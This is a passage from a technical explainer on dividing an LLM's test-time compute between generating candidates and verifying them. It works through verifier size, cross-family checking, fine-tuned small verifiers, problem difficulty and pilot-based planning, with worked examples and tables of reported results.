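With one check per candidate and λ = 1, this is N + N/r. Whatever the verifier's size, a full-length check uses as much compute as a full solution from the same model. If each check is a third as long as a candidate, the eight candidates and their checks take as much compute as 3.6 large-model solutions. With full-length checks, counting the text that the verifier reads raises the total to 148 units, or 17 large-model solutions. Caching can't reduce this because the large model has not processed the candidates before. At prices where reading costs a fifth as much as writing, the total is equivalent to ten or eleven large-model solutions.

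A large verifier therefore has to outperform the same model used as a solver. Suppose the small model solves a problem 10% of the time and the large one solves it 40% of the time. Eight small-model candidates have 57% coverage, so even a perfect verifier can't exceed 57% accuracy. Nine large-model solutions have 99% coverage, and a majority vote will usually pick the right answer if the wrong ones are scattered. The large model is more useful as a verifier when the small model is right fairly often and the large model recognizes correct solutions more reliably than it writes them.

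### The same model as solver and as verifier

Early evidence favored using the larger model as the generator. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) varied the sizes of the generator and the scoring verifier separately in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse. The generator writes each candidate once and the verifier reads it once, so the two pairings take about the same number of operations, which makes the comparison fairer than most from that period. It is weaker evidence about generative verifiers, which can reason about a candidate before judging it.

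*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compares the two roles directly, using multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, wrote eight candidates per question. A second model then watched the video, saw all eight candidates, and picked an answer. In a separate run, it answered the same questions without seeing any candidates. The table shows the results for the two strongest verifiers, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for each verifier answering alone were calculated from the reported differences.

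| Test set | Verifier | Vote over eight candidates | Verifier answering alone | Verifier choosing among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | Muse | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| TempCompass | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.1% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Video-Holmes | Muse | 59.1% | 59.4% | 61.9% |
| Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 54.1% | 62.0% |
| MLVU-Test | Muse | 73.2% | 68.3% | 74.0% |
| MLVU-Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.9% | 59.7% | 70.9% |
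| VRBench | Muse | 91.0% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| VRBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9% | 85.3% | 89.3% |

On TempCompass, Muse scored about a point higher answering alone than verifying candidates, so generating the candidates wasted compute, even though Muse beat the vote by 8 points as a verifier. This was the only one of the eight cases in which answering alone worked best. On VRBench, voting beat both strong models, whether they verified candidates or answered alone. On Video-Holmes, choosing among the candidates beat both voting and answering alone.

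These results don't show which role is better at equal compute. The verifier made one pass over all eight candidates, which takes far less compute than the eight separate checks in the price example. But when the verifier answered alone, it had only one attempt, and the compute saved on candidates could have gone to more attempts. The paper makes no claim about compute efficiency.

The scoring also favors the verifier, because it gives credit for correct answers that none of the candidates gave. When only answers from the candidates count, Muse's accuracy on TempCompass falls from 87.2% to 83.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over voting on Video-Holmes falls from 3.1 points to 1.8, which is too small to be statistically reliable given the number of comparisons.

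A verifier can become much more accurate when it sees the candidates and still be less accurate than a vote over them. Phi-3.5-Vision, a much weaker model, answered 32.5% of the Video-Holmes questions correctly on its own and 51.8% when it saw the candidates, but a vote over those candidates scored 58.9%. On another test set, EgoSchema, Phi-3.5-Vision chose option A up to 8 percentage points more often than A was correct. A developer therefore needs to compare a verifier with both the vote and the answers it gives without seeing the candidates. The second comparison takes one extra call per test question.

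### Which errors a stronger verifier catches

The most detailed evidence on verifier strength comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, a separate work from *CoBa*, whose first author is also named Zhou. They tested 15 models, 14 of them open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and the other GPT-4o. The 12 test sets contained 2,347 math problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems that require reasoning about a text or a scientific question. Every model served as both generator and verifier:

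1. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each problem.
2. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.
3. For each model and problem, they selected eight solutions, four correct and four wrong where possible.
4. Each verifier reasoned in writing about each selected solution and gave one verdict.

Verifiers accepted fewer of the correct solutions on harder problems, probably because a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly gave a probability of 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. How often verifiers accepted wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

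If a larger verifier judges a solution by solving the problem itself, it is most reliable on problems it could have solved without the candidates, which limits what it can add.

Generator strength mostly affected how often verifiers caught wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver. Its false acceptance rate f was therefore 0.32 for the weak generator and 0.83 for the strong one. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both, and each generator is right half the time, verification raises the precision ceiling to 75% for the weak generator but only 53% for the strong one.

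Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the generators make. They used a language model to search nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for surface errors, such as contradictions, slips in arithmetic and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors. Their wrong solutions tended to be coherent, with an early mistake carried through. The two Qwen models may also be prone to some of the same mistakes, which would exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%. But the trend held for nearly every verifier, including the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two Qwen3 models that reason at length before judging.

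A verifier's skill at solving problems predicted its accuracy as a judge, but the strength of this relationship depended on the difficulty of the problems. Accuracy here is the average of the rates at which a verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones. On math problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged with about 70% accuracy. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy as a judge rose steadily with solving ability. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points.

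The Qwen models also show why parameter count is a poor guide to a verifier's value. Parameter count determines a verifier's cost in the formula, but any benefit comes from the model's ability. Qwen3-32B was a better solver than the older Qwen2.5-72B, with less than half the parameters.

### What the stronger verifier adds for its compute

Zhou and colleagues then used the verifiers to filter all 64 solutions and measured the share of accepted solutions that were correct, averaged over problems. This corresponds to the precision ceiling rather than to best-of-N. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B was small on the easiest and hardest problems, and it shrank as the generator became stronger. In those cases, verification with either model added about 10 points at most. A small verifier can replace a large one there, but a developer might do better to skip verification.

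As a verifier, GPT-4o helped weak and medium generators most. On 181 fairly easy math problems, with average success rates of 70% to 80%, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without verification. Filtering both models' solutions with GPT-4o cut the gap to 2.5 points, a 75.7% reduction. Across all problems in each subject area, verification usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

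The small generator can close the gap without saving much compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so Zhou and colleagues assumed 100 billion parameters in their compute estimates. The table uses that assumption to estimate the compute for generating one candidate and checking it once, in units of billions of parameters times the length of a candidate.

| Models | Check as long as the candidate | Check a third as long |
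|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, checked by GPT-4o | 109 | 42 |
| Gemma2-27B, checked by GPT-4o | 127 | 60 |
| Gemma2-27B, unchecked | 27 | 27 |

With full-length checks, switching to the smaller generator saves only 14% of the compute, because GPT-4o uses most of it. The smaller generator with a GPT-4o check takes four times as much compute as the larger one without a check. The smaller generator may be a good choice for a developer who has already decided to use the verifier, but the result is a weaker argument for adding the verifier in the first place.

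Another of the paper's comparisons, on the same 181 problems, seems more favorable to a large verifier. It pairs GPT-4o as the verifier with Qwen3-4B, a small generator that is already accurate on these problems.

| Setup | Success rate | GPT-4o tokens written | Qwen3-4B tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 93.8% | 0 | 551 |
| GPT-4o alone | 95.2% | 482 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, checked by GPT-4o | 95.4% | 193 | 551 |

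GPT-4o was about as accurate when verifying answers as when solving the problems itself, and it wrote about 40% as many tokens. But these token counts appear to be averages per response, and the experiment drew 64 candidates per problem. Checking all 64 would take about 12,400 GPT-4o tokens, or 26 times as many as one GPT-4o solution. A system could still achieve most of the reported token savings by stopping at the first candidate GPT-4o accepts. These problems are easy enough that this would probably take little more than one check on average.

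The saving also depends on how GPT-4o's reading is counted. To judge a candidate, it reads about 551 tokens and writes 193. Counting only written tokens, this is 60% less than solving the problem. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, judging costs as much as writing about 303 tokens, and the saving falls to 37%. GPT-4o also processes more tokens in total as a verifier (744) than as a solver (482). Using it as a verifier therefore saves money for someone who pays by the token and runs the small model cheaply, but it doesn't reduce total compute.

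The comparison also leaves out voting among candidates. If we assume GPT-4o has 100 billion parameters, using it to write a 193-token check takes as many operations as generating almost nine more candidates with Qwen3-4B. A vote over ten candidates might close the 1.6-point gap without GPT-4o.

### A different verifier or a larger one

Some of the benefit of a large verifier may come from its being a different model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine test sets that ranged from Sudoku to factual questions. They grouped the models into families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and compared three arrangements: a model checking its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of other families. They measured the benefit as

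verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. For a single problem, this is the precision ceiling's advantage over an unchecked candidate.

One study tested verifier gain on all 144 generator-verifier pairings of 12 models, including each model paired with itself. Each pair drew up to ten solutions per problem and stopped at the first one the verifier accepted. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more in practice, and this correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

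The measure is better for ranking pairs than for predicting the size of the improvement, because it pools easy and hard problems. Suppose a generator solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones on both. Pooled precision is 75%, which is 25 points above the generator's average of 50%. But a system that samples until the verifier accepts a solution is correct 96% of the time on the first problem and 25% on the second, for an average of 61% and an actual gain of 11 points. The pooled figure is too high because most of the accepted solutions come from the easy problem.

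Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and usually largest when they checked solutions from another model family. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own solutions, and they were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from other models in their family. When they checked solutions from other families, they accepted slightly fewer wrong ones than weaker solvers did.

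Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were, using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Across model families, gains were also lower when the solutions were more similar.

Larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false acceptance rate f didn't reliably fall with size and often rose. The precision ceiling depends on τ/f, and a good verifier's true acceptance rate τ has little room to improve. In the running example, where p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the ceiling is 56.3%. Raising τ to 1 lifts it only to 58.8%, while halving f lifts it to 72.0%. A larger verifier whose main improvement is rejecting fewer correct solutions is therefore worth little, except on hard problems where τ starts low.

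Training Qwen3 models to reason raised their accuracy as solvers by 35.4% on average and made them better at checking other families' solutions, but it reduced the gain from checking their own. One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a separate check by the same model repeats that work. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

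Switching to a verifier of the same size from another family leaves r at 1 and uses no extra compute, so it is sensible to try this before moving to a larger model. Switching families may help less among the strongest models, since the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested shared many errors despite coming from different companies.

Whether a stronger verifier helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on math, Sudoku and logic problems than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but checking a fact usually requires already knowing it, and a large model that knows the fact could answer the question itself.

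### Training a small verifier instead

Fine-tuning is another way to improve a verifier without making it larger. On MATH, Singhi and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier from their main experiment with a version of the model that received only instructions and two examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned verifier reached the same accuracy with up to 16 times less total compute, even though its checks could be twice as long, and its best accuracy was higher.

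Fine-tuning therefore doubled the compute per check in the formula. Replacing the prompted 8-billion-parameter verifier with a prompted 70-billion-parameter one would multiply that compute by 8.75. A check from the larger model therefore takes more than four times as much compute as one from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. Singhi and colleagues always used a verifier the same size as the generator, so their experiments don't show whether the fine-tuned small verifier or the prompted large one would select better answers for an 8-billion-parameter generator.

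Zhang and colleagues compared small trained verifiers with a more capable prompted one. Their Gemma verifiers, with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters, all chose better answers on GSM8K than a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro that made the same number of checks. The small models could surpass Gemini even though it wrote their training checks, because it had reference solutions when it wrote them.

The training data mattered too. Verifiers did better when the researchers gave Gemini the reference solutions and when the data included several checks of each solution. Adding examples of correct solutions also helped, so learning to solve problems made the models better at judging solutions. Adding too many of these examples made the verifiers worse.

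Among the trained verifiers, the larger Gemma models still judged MATH solutions more accurately and chose better answers. This comparison held the number of checks fixed, but a 9-billion-parameter verifier takes 4.5 times as much compute per token as a 2-billion-parameter one. With the compute the larger model needs for 32 checks per candidate, the smaller one could make 144, or it could check more candidates. The extra checks would probably add little, because repeating a check doesn't correct errors the verifier makes consistently. Once more calls stop helping, a larger verifier may be a better use of the remaining budget, provided it doesn't make the same errors.

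A developer pays for training once instead of on every question. For the fine-tuned Llama, GPT-4o wrote 120,000 checks before filtering. A system that checks eight candidates 32 times each makes 256 checks per question, so it reaches 120,000 after about 470 questions. GPT-4o's calls cost more than the small model's, and fine-tuning also takes compute, but a service that answers many thousands of similar questions could recover both expenses.

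A small specialist verifier needs questions similar to those it was trained on. The Gemma verifiers' training carried over to harder math, but outside math the verifier that Fadeeva and colleagues trained helped less than extra votes. For a mixed stream of questions, a large general-purpose verifier may justify its extra compute by working where the small specialist doesn't, but it still has to beat having the same large model answer the questions directly.

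## How does problem difficulty shift the best split?

One split is unlikely to suit both easy and hard problems, where a hard problem is one the generator rarely solves. Few candidates for a hard problem are correct, which is a reason to generate more. But the majority vote is then often wrong, so there is also reason to use more of the budget for verification.

### An easy problem and a hard one

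Iyengar's success formula for accept/reject selection shows how these two effects combine. As before, the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, and each candidate and each verification call uses one unit. The generator solves the easy problem on 70% of attempts and the hard one on 5%. The table compares one verification call per candidate with a majority vote of three independent calls.

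| Budget (units) | Easy, one call | Easy, three calls | Hard, one call | Hard, three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.0% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| 16 | 87.5% | 90.9% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| 32 | 87.5% | 91.3% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

Three verifier calls per candidate are already ahead at 12 units on the easy problem (89.8% against 87.5%), but only catch up at 16 units on the hard one. With three calls, the verifier accepts about 75% of candidates for the easy problem but only 25% for the hard one, so the system needs more candidates on the hard problem to have one it can submit. At 16 units it has four candidates, and on the hard problem the verifier rejects all four 31% of the time.

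At large budgets, the extra calls multiply the odds of success by 1.5 on both problems, because they raise τ/f from 3 to 4.5. The easy problem has little room to improve, so its ceiling rises only from 87.5% to 91.3%, a relative gain of 4%. The hard problem's ceiling rises from 13.6% to 19.1%, a relative gain of 40%. In percentage points, the two gains are much closer, and at 32 units they are almost equal.

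At the same budget, the hard problem needs more candidates and fewer verification calls on each. If K, the number of calls per candidate, can take any odd value, the best split at 32 units is 4 candidates with 7 calls each on the easy problem and 8 candidates with 3 calls each on the hard one. At 64 units, it is 4 candidates with 15 calls each on the easy problem and 8 with 7 each on the hard one. Errors that repeat across calls would lower the best K for both problems.

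On the easy problem, a majority vote does better than any of these splits, so it needs no verifier. Even if all the wrong candidates gave the same answer, a vote over 16 candidates would be right 95% of the time, and a vote over 32 would be right 99%. The hard problem needs a verifier as well as a large pool, because a vote over many candidates almost always fails if any wrong answer is clearly more common than the right one.

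### Experiments that separate easy from hard problems

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* reports a similar pattern on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, the researchers worked out in hindsight the lowest-budget combination of candidates to generate and candidates to verify, with a reward model choosing which to verify first. Easy problems often needed only a small pool of candidates and one check, while hard problems could need orders of magnitude more candidates but only several checks. The verifier was a set of hidden tests, which the paper treats as exact, so K was always 1. The analysis covers only problems with at least one correct candidate.

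Singhi and colleagues tested an imperfect verifier, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with 32 calls per candidate, on the easiest and hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. It helped more on the hardest level, where it improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. A rise from 30% to 39% of problems solved would be an improvement of that size. If voting already solved 90% of the problems on a level, no verifier could improve on it by more than about 11%, so part of the difference between levels comes from measuring gains in relative terms.

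The samples are also small. The 128 test problems are spread over five levels, an average of about 26 each, so one problem changes a level's score by about 4 percentage points. The near-doubling of the score on AIME 2024, where the problems are harder still, is consistent with the same pattern. But Singhi and colleagues fitted their exponents for N and K to all levels together, so the fits don't show whether N should grow faster on hard problems.

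Researchers were already matching the method to the difficulty before anyone fitted these exponents. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, worked with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and 500 MATH problems:

1. They drew 2,048 samples per problem and sorted the problems into five equal bins by success rate.
2. Within each bin, they compared a weighted vote over complete solutions with beam search. Both used a scoring verifier that rates each step.
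3. They repeated the comparison with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 generations.
4. They picked the best method for each bin on half of its problems, measured it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

In the two easiest bins, beam search got worse as the budget grew, because it increasingly found solutions that the verifier scored too highly. Some ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. In the third and fourth bins, beam search consistently beat the weighted vote. In the hardest bin, neither method made much progress. Choosing the method by bin with 16 generations was about as accurate as a weighted vote with 64.

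A second experiment used a model fine-tuned to revise its own answers. The model did best on easy problems when it spent the whole budget revising one answer repeatedly, while on harder problems it often did best with a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the mix for each difficulty bin beat independent sampling with as little as a quarter of the generations (64 versus 256).

These savings leave out the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty, which is 128 times a budget of 16 generations. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and say they left the samples out for simplicity. They also varied how the search used its scores, not how many checks each candidate got, so their results support adapting to difficulty in general rather than any particular K. The bins may not carry over to other models. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method also depends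 on the generator and on the verifier that scores the steps.

### When the verifier's accuracy also changes

The worked example assumes the verifier has the same error rates on both problems, but real verifiers behave differently on hard problems. For the eight judges on GPQA, Iyengar reports rank correlations with question difficulty of 0.54 for the true acceptance rate and 0.65 for the false acceptance rate. Iyengar describes the same link in software tasks as a verifier being "more lenient on easy issues", which suggests that the GPQA judges also accept smaller shares of both correct and incorrect answers on harder questions.

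Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern for correct candidates in their study of 15 models, but no consistent trend for wrong ones. Two Qwen3 models they added, which reason at length before judging, accepted fewer wrong candidates on easier problems, the opposite of the pattern on GPQA.

One possible explanation is the mix of generators. Iyengar's candidates came from one model, while Zhou and colleagues pooled candidates from 15. Strong generators rarely fail on easy problems, so weak generators, whose errors are easier to spot, produce a larger share of the wrong solutions to those problems. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of a weak generator's wrong solutions to easy problems and 30% of its wrong solutions to hard ones. For a strong generator, the rates are 80% and 70%. If the weak generator writes three-quarters of the wrong solutions to easy problems but half of those to hard problems,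 the verifier accepts 50% of the pooled wrong solutions at each difficulty, and the trend within each generator disappears from the pooled data.

The way a verifier works could also matter. Some verifiers solve the problem themselves and accept a candidate only if the answers match. Suppose such a verifier solves a question with m answer options with probability v, and otherwise it and any wrong candidate each pick a wrong option at random. Then

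τ = v and f = (1 − v)/(m − 1)

With four options, a verifier that solves 80% of easy questions accepts 80% of correct candidates and 7% of wrong ones. If it solves 30% of hard questions, it accepts 30% of correct candidates and 23% of wrong ones. False acceptances therefore rise with difficulty, as they did for the two reasoning models. With three options, a verifier that never finds the answer accepts no correct candidates (τ = 0) and half of the wrong ones (f = 50%), which is worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why verifiers scored below chance on some hard multiple-choice questions. The GPQA judges may have worked differently, for example by rejecting more candidates, both correct and wrong, when they were unsure. Neither study tests these explanations against each other.

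The next table shows how such changes would affect the hard problem in the worked example.

| Verifier on the hard problem | 16 units, one call | 16 units, three calls | 32 units, one call | 32 units, three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (τ = 0.9, f = 0.3) | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 17.3% |
| Accepts fewer correct candidates (τ = 0.6, f = 0.3) | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Accepts fewer of both (τ = 0.6, f = 0.2) | 11.8% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 16.7% |

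If a verifier becomes stricter on hard problems, more of the budget has to go to finding a candidate it will accept, so extra verifier calls start to help only at a larger budget. Using a majority verdict makes this worse if τ falls below one half. For example, a verifier that accepts a correct candidate on 40% of single calls accepts it only 35% of the time by a majority of three.

Scoring verifiers can lose almost all their value on hard problems. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, screened nine of them on GPQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 20% of the time. Given one correct and one wrong candidate, the verifiers would have picked the correct one 44% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. When Bae set a Qwen verifier's thresholds so that it accepted 5% of wrong candidates, it accepted 54% of correct candidates on hard MATH-500 problems but only 3% on hard GPQA questions.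 The difference in subject may explain some of that gap, but on questions like the hard GPQA ones, the budget is better spent on a different verifier than on more candidates for this one to score.

Measuring a verifier on easy and hard problems together can hide the weakness. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues, Iyengar found that a verifier gave higher average scores to issues that the agent solved more often. It ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one 79% of the time across all issues, but 75% of the time when both attempts were at the same issue. The lower figure is the relevant one for selection, because a system chooses among attempts at the same problem.

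### Problems with no correct candidate

When every candidate is wrong, no split can succeed. Bae had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, attempt each of 200 harder MATH-500 problems 64 times, and it failed every attempt on 33% of them. But whether a problem is hopeless depends on the budget, because thousands of samples can include a correct candidate even if the generator almost never produces one.

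Checks can still be useful on a hopeless problem if the system is allowed to decline to answer. With the verifier from the example and a budget of 32 units, the system submits a wrong answer 99.7% of the time when it makes one call on each of 16 candidates, but 86% of the time when it makes three independent calls on each of eight. Best-of-N and majority voting always submit an answer, so they don't have this benefit.

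If many problems share one budget, it makes sense to spend less on the hopeless ones. After N attempts at a problem, one more raises coverage by

p(1 − p)^N

which is largest when p = 1/(N + 1). After 15 attempts, a sixteenth adds 2.3 percentage points if the generator solves the problem 5% of the time. It adds only 0.1 points at a solve rate of either 0.1% or 30%, because the first problem will probably stay unsolved and the second almost certainly has a correct candidate already. The best number of attempts therefore rises with difficulty at first and then falls to zero.

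Many published methods give harder problems more attempts. Bae tested several such rules on stored samples, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, and gave each rule the true solve rates. When the generator succeeded on more than a quarter of attempts overall, the best rule achieved at least half of the possible improvement over an equal division. When it succeeded on less than a tenth, the same rule achieved at most 13%. These tests measured coverage, so they show how to divide candidates among problems but not how many checks each candidate should get.

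### Estimating difficulty without labels

A deployed system doesn't know the solve rate and has to estimate it. Snell and colleagues also sorted problems by the verifier's average score instead of by correct answers. The savings were similar at small budgets but shrank at larger ones. This method still used 2,048 samples per problem.

Zhou and colleagues needed only eight samples from Qwen2.5-3B, and measured how much the final answers disagreed. If a fraction p_j of the n samples give answer j,

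difficulty = −Σ p_j log p_j / log n

The result is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if all differ. It is 0.58 if four of the eight samples give one answer, two give another, and the remaining two each give a unique answer. Their main findings about how difficulty affects verification held up with this estimate. Eight samples of ordinary length from the 3-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as three candidates from an 8-billion-parameter generator.

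Sampling from the generator itself wastes even less. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), the first few samples for each question determine how many more it gets, and they also count in the final vote. Samples from a separate small model don't contribute to the answer. When Bae counted 16 of them per problem against the budget on hard problem sets, the share solved was 1.7 to 4.2 points lower than when the generator took turns among the unsolved problems. The small model failed on nearly everything, so its samples were little help in predicting which problems the generator could solve.

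A strong model can rate difficulty from the problem text without any sampling, but difficulty depends on the generator. Bae had Gemini and Claude models rate 128 MATH problems, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.89). Their correlation with solve rates was about 0.8 for Llama-3-70B and 0.7 for Llama-3-8B, but below 0.4 for the much weaker Pythia models. MATH's difficulty labels have the same limitation. Snell and colleagues found them less useful than solve rates for predicting which method would work. The hardest level in Singhi and colleagues' comparison therefore probably includes some problems that Llama found easy.

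Difficulty estimates based on disagreement fail when a generator keeps making the same mistake. Eight identical wrong answers give a difficulty of 0, so the system would treat the problem as easy and rely on the vote, even though a verifier could help most in this case. Small samples also can't separate hard problems from ones the generator can't solve. A generator that solves a problem 5% of the time fails on all eight attempts 66% of the time, and it needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

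## How can the split be chosen for a particular task?

A developer can measure the generator and verifier on a set of problems with reference answers, then calculate which split should work best on new problems of the same kind. Eight samples on each of a hundred problems give a fair picture of how difficulty varies across the task, even though eight samples reveal little about any single problem. Alternatively, the system can work without advance measurements by starting each problem with little compute and deciding as it goes whether to generate, verify or stop.

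### Planning from a labeled pilot

Iyengar built a planning method called SPLIT on the success formula from the discussion of repeated verification calls. It has five steps:

1. The generator writes 8 to 64 candidates for each problem in a pilot set. The verifier judges them, and the developer uses reference answers to mark each one right or wrong.
2. A statistical fit estimates how solve rates vary across problems.
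3. Another fit estimates τ, f and how often repeated calls share an error. If there are several generators, it also estimates how strongly they tend to fail on the same problems.
4. The planner lists the possible configurations. Each combines a generator (or a mix of two) with a value of K, and N is then as large as the budget allows.
5. The planner calculates the average success of each configuration over the estimated mix of problems and picks the highest.

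The fit in step 2 keeps the planner from treating every unsolved pilot problem as hopeless. It describes the solve rates by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After k correct candidates out of n, the estimated solve rate for a problem is

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

If α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the average solve rate is 25%. A problem with no correct candidates out of eight then gets an estimate of 5% instead of 0%, and one with eight out of eight gets 85%.

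Iyengar ran the pilot on half of each test set, with 32 candidates per problem, and tested the chosen configuration on the other half. The table shows regret, which is how many percentage points a method falls short of the best configuration in hindsight, averaged over budgets. For MATH and CodeContests, Iyengar used a simulated verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and, on average, 10% of wrong ones. For MATH-500 and GPQA, Iyengar used the verdicts of the eight language-model judges.

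| Method | MATH | CodeContests | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Singhi exponents, adapted | 11.95 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Always one call per candidate | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls per candidate | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The 12-point loss on MATH is weak evidence against the exponents that Singhi and colleagues fitted. They studied one generator at a time and made no claim about which model to use, whereas Iyengar's adaptation always uses the generator that did best in the pilot, Llama-3-70B. Each candidate from that model takes 8.75 units, compared with one unit for Llama-3-8B. At a budget of 4 units, the adapted rule can't generate even one candidate, so it submits nothing. With the same budget, SPLIT draws three candidates from the 8B model, using 1.25 units to generate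 and check each one, and solves 36% of the problems. If the budgets were 4, 16, 64 and 256 units, as in another of Iyengar's experiments, the failure at 4 units accounts for at least 9 of the 12 points.

GPQA is a fairer test because it used real judges and the choice was how much to verify. Starting from one call per candidate at 16 units, an exponent of 0.39 raises K only to about 5 at 1,024 units. Raising K this way did better than either fixed value but fell 1.2 points short of the best choice. Fixing K at nine did worst, probably because of the small budgets, since 16 units then cover only one candidate. On MATH-500, where extra calls added nothing, every method except fixing K at nine came within 0.1 points of the best.

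These regrets are measured against only four options, K = 1, 3, 5 or 9. They also exclude the pilot's compute. On GPQA, the pilot generates 32 candidates for each of 323 questions and eight verdicts per candidate, which takes about 93,000 units. That is enough to answer 363 questions at 256 units each, so the pilot makes sense for a service that will answer many thousands of similar questions.

### Why a poor forecast can still pick the right split

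SPLIT only has to put the configurations in the right order. Let e be the forecast success of a configuration minus its true success. The planner picks the configuration with the highest forecast, so

regret ≤ e(chosen) − e(best)

An error that raises every forecast by the same amount cancels out. For example, suppose a task contains equal numbers of the easy and hard problems from the previous section, which have solve rates of 70% and 5% and the same verifier. Suppose also that a careless planner assumes every problem has the average solve rate of 37.5%.

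| Budget (units) | Calls per candidate | True success | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 48.9% | 61.0% |
| 8 | 3 | 46.9% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 1 | 50.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 3 | 52.1% | 68.4% |

The forecasts are 8 to 16 points too high, but they lead to the right choice at both budgets.

Iyengar's measurements show the same effect. On MATH, the largest forecast error averaged 11.1 points, while regret was 0.54. Much of the error came from which problems happened to fall in the pilot half, and this shifted all the forecasts together. SPLIT is therefore better at choosing a split than at predicting how well that split will perform. For coverage alone, a simple power law fitted to the pilot data gave slightly better forecasts, with an average error of 2.6 points against 3.3.

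Errors that favor some configurations over others do more harm. A version of SPLIT that fits the correlation between judges had a regret of 0.54 points on MATH and 0.11 on GPQA. When Iyengar had the planner assume that all errors were independent, regret rose to 1.69 and 0.53. Assuming independence also overstates the gain from mixing generators. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on MATH, the planner predicted a gain of 5 points under this assumption, while SPLIT predicted 2.4. The actual gain was 1.6 points, because the two models mostly fail on the same problems.

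Prices can change which configuration is best, since they determine how many candidates from each model fit within a budget. On MATH, a candidate from Llama-3-70B takes 7.8 times as much compute as one from Llama-3-8B, after accounting for solution length. With Iyengar's exponent γ at 0.7, which imitates typical prices, the ratio falls to about 4.1. One candidate from the large model still slightly exceeds the smallest budget of 4 units, and always using the strongest generator still lost 10.4 points. At γ = 0.5, which imitates waiting time, the ratio is about 2.6, and a candidate from the large model fits within every budget.

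On CodeContests, with real test programs as the verifier, SPLIT's regret stayed between 0.45 and 0.62 points under all five pricing schemes Iyengar tried. When large models cost little or nothing extra per token, always using the strongest one was about half a point better than SPLIT. A developer who pays nearly the same for every model may not need a pilot to choose the generator.

### Ranking candidates before verifying them

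A plan made in advance uses the same N and K for every problem, which wastes compute on easy ones. The system in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* instead adapts to each problem as it runs. It ranks candidates by a score that takes little compute, then calls an exact verifier that takes more, and continues until a candidate passes.

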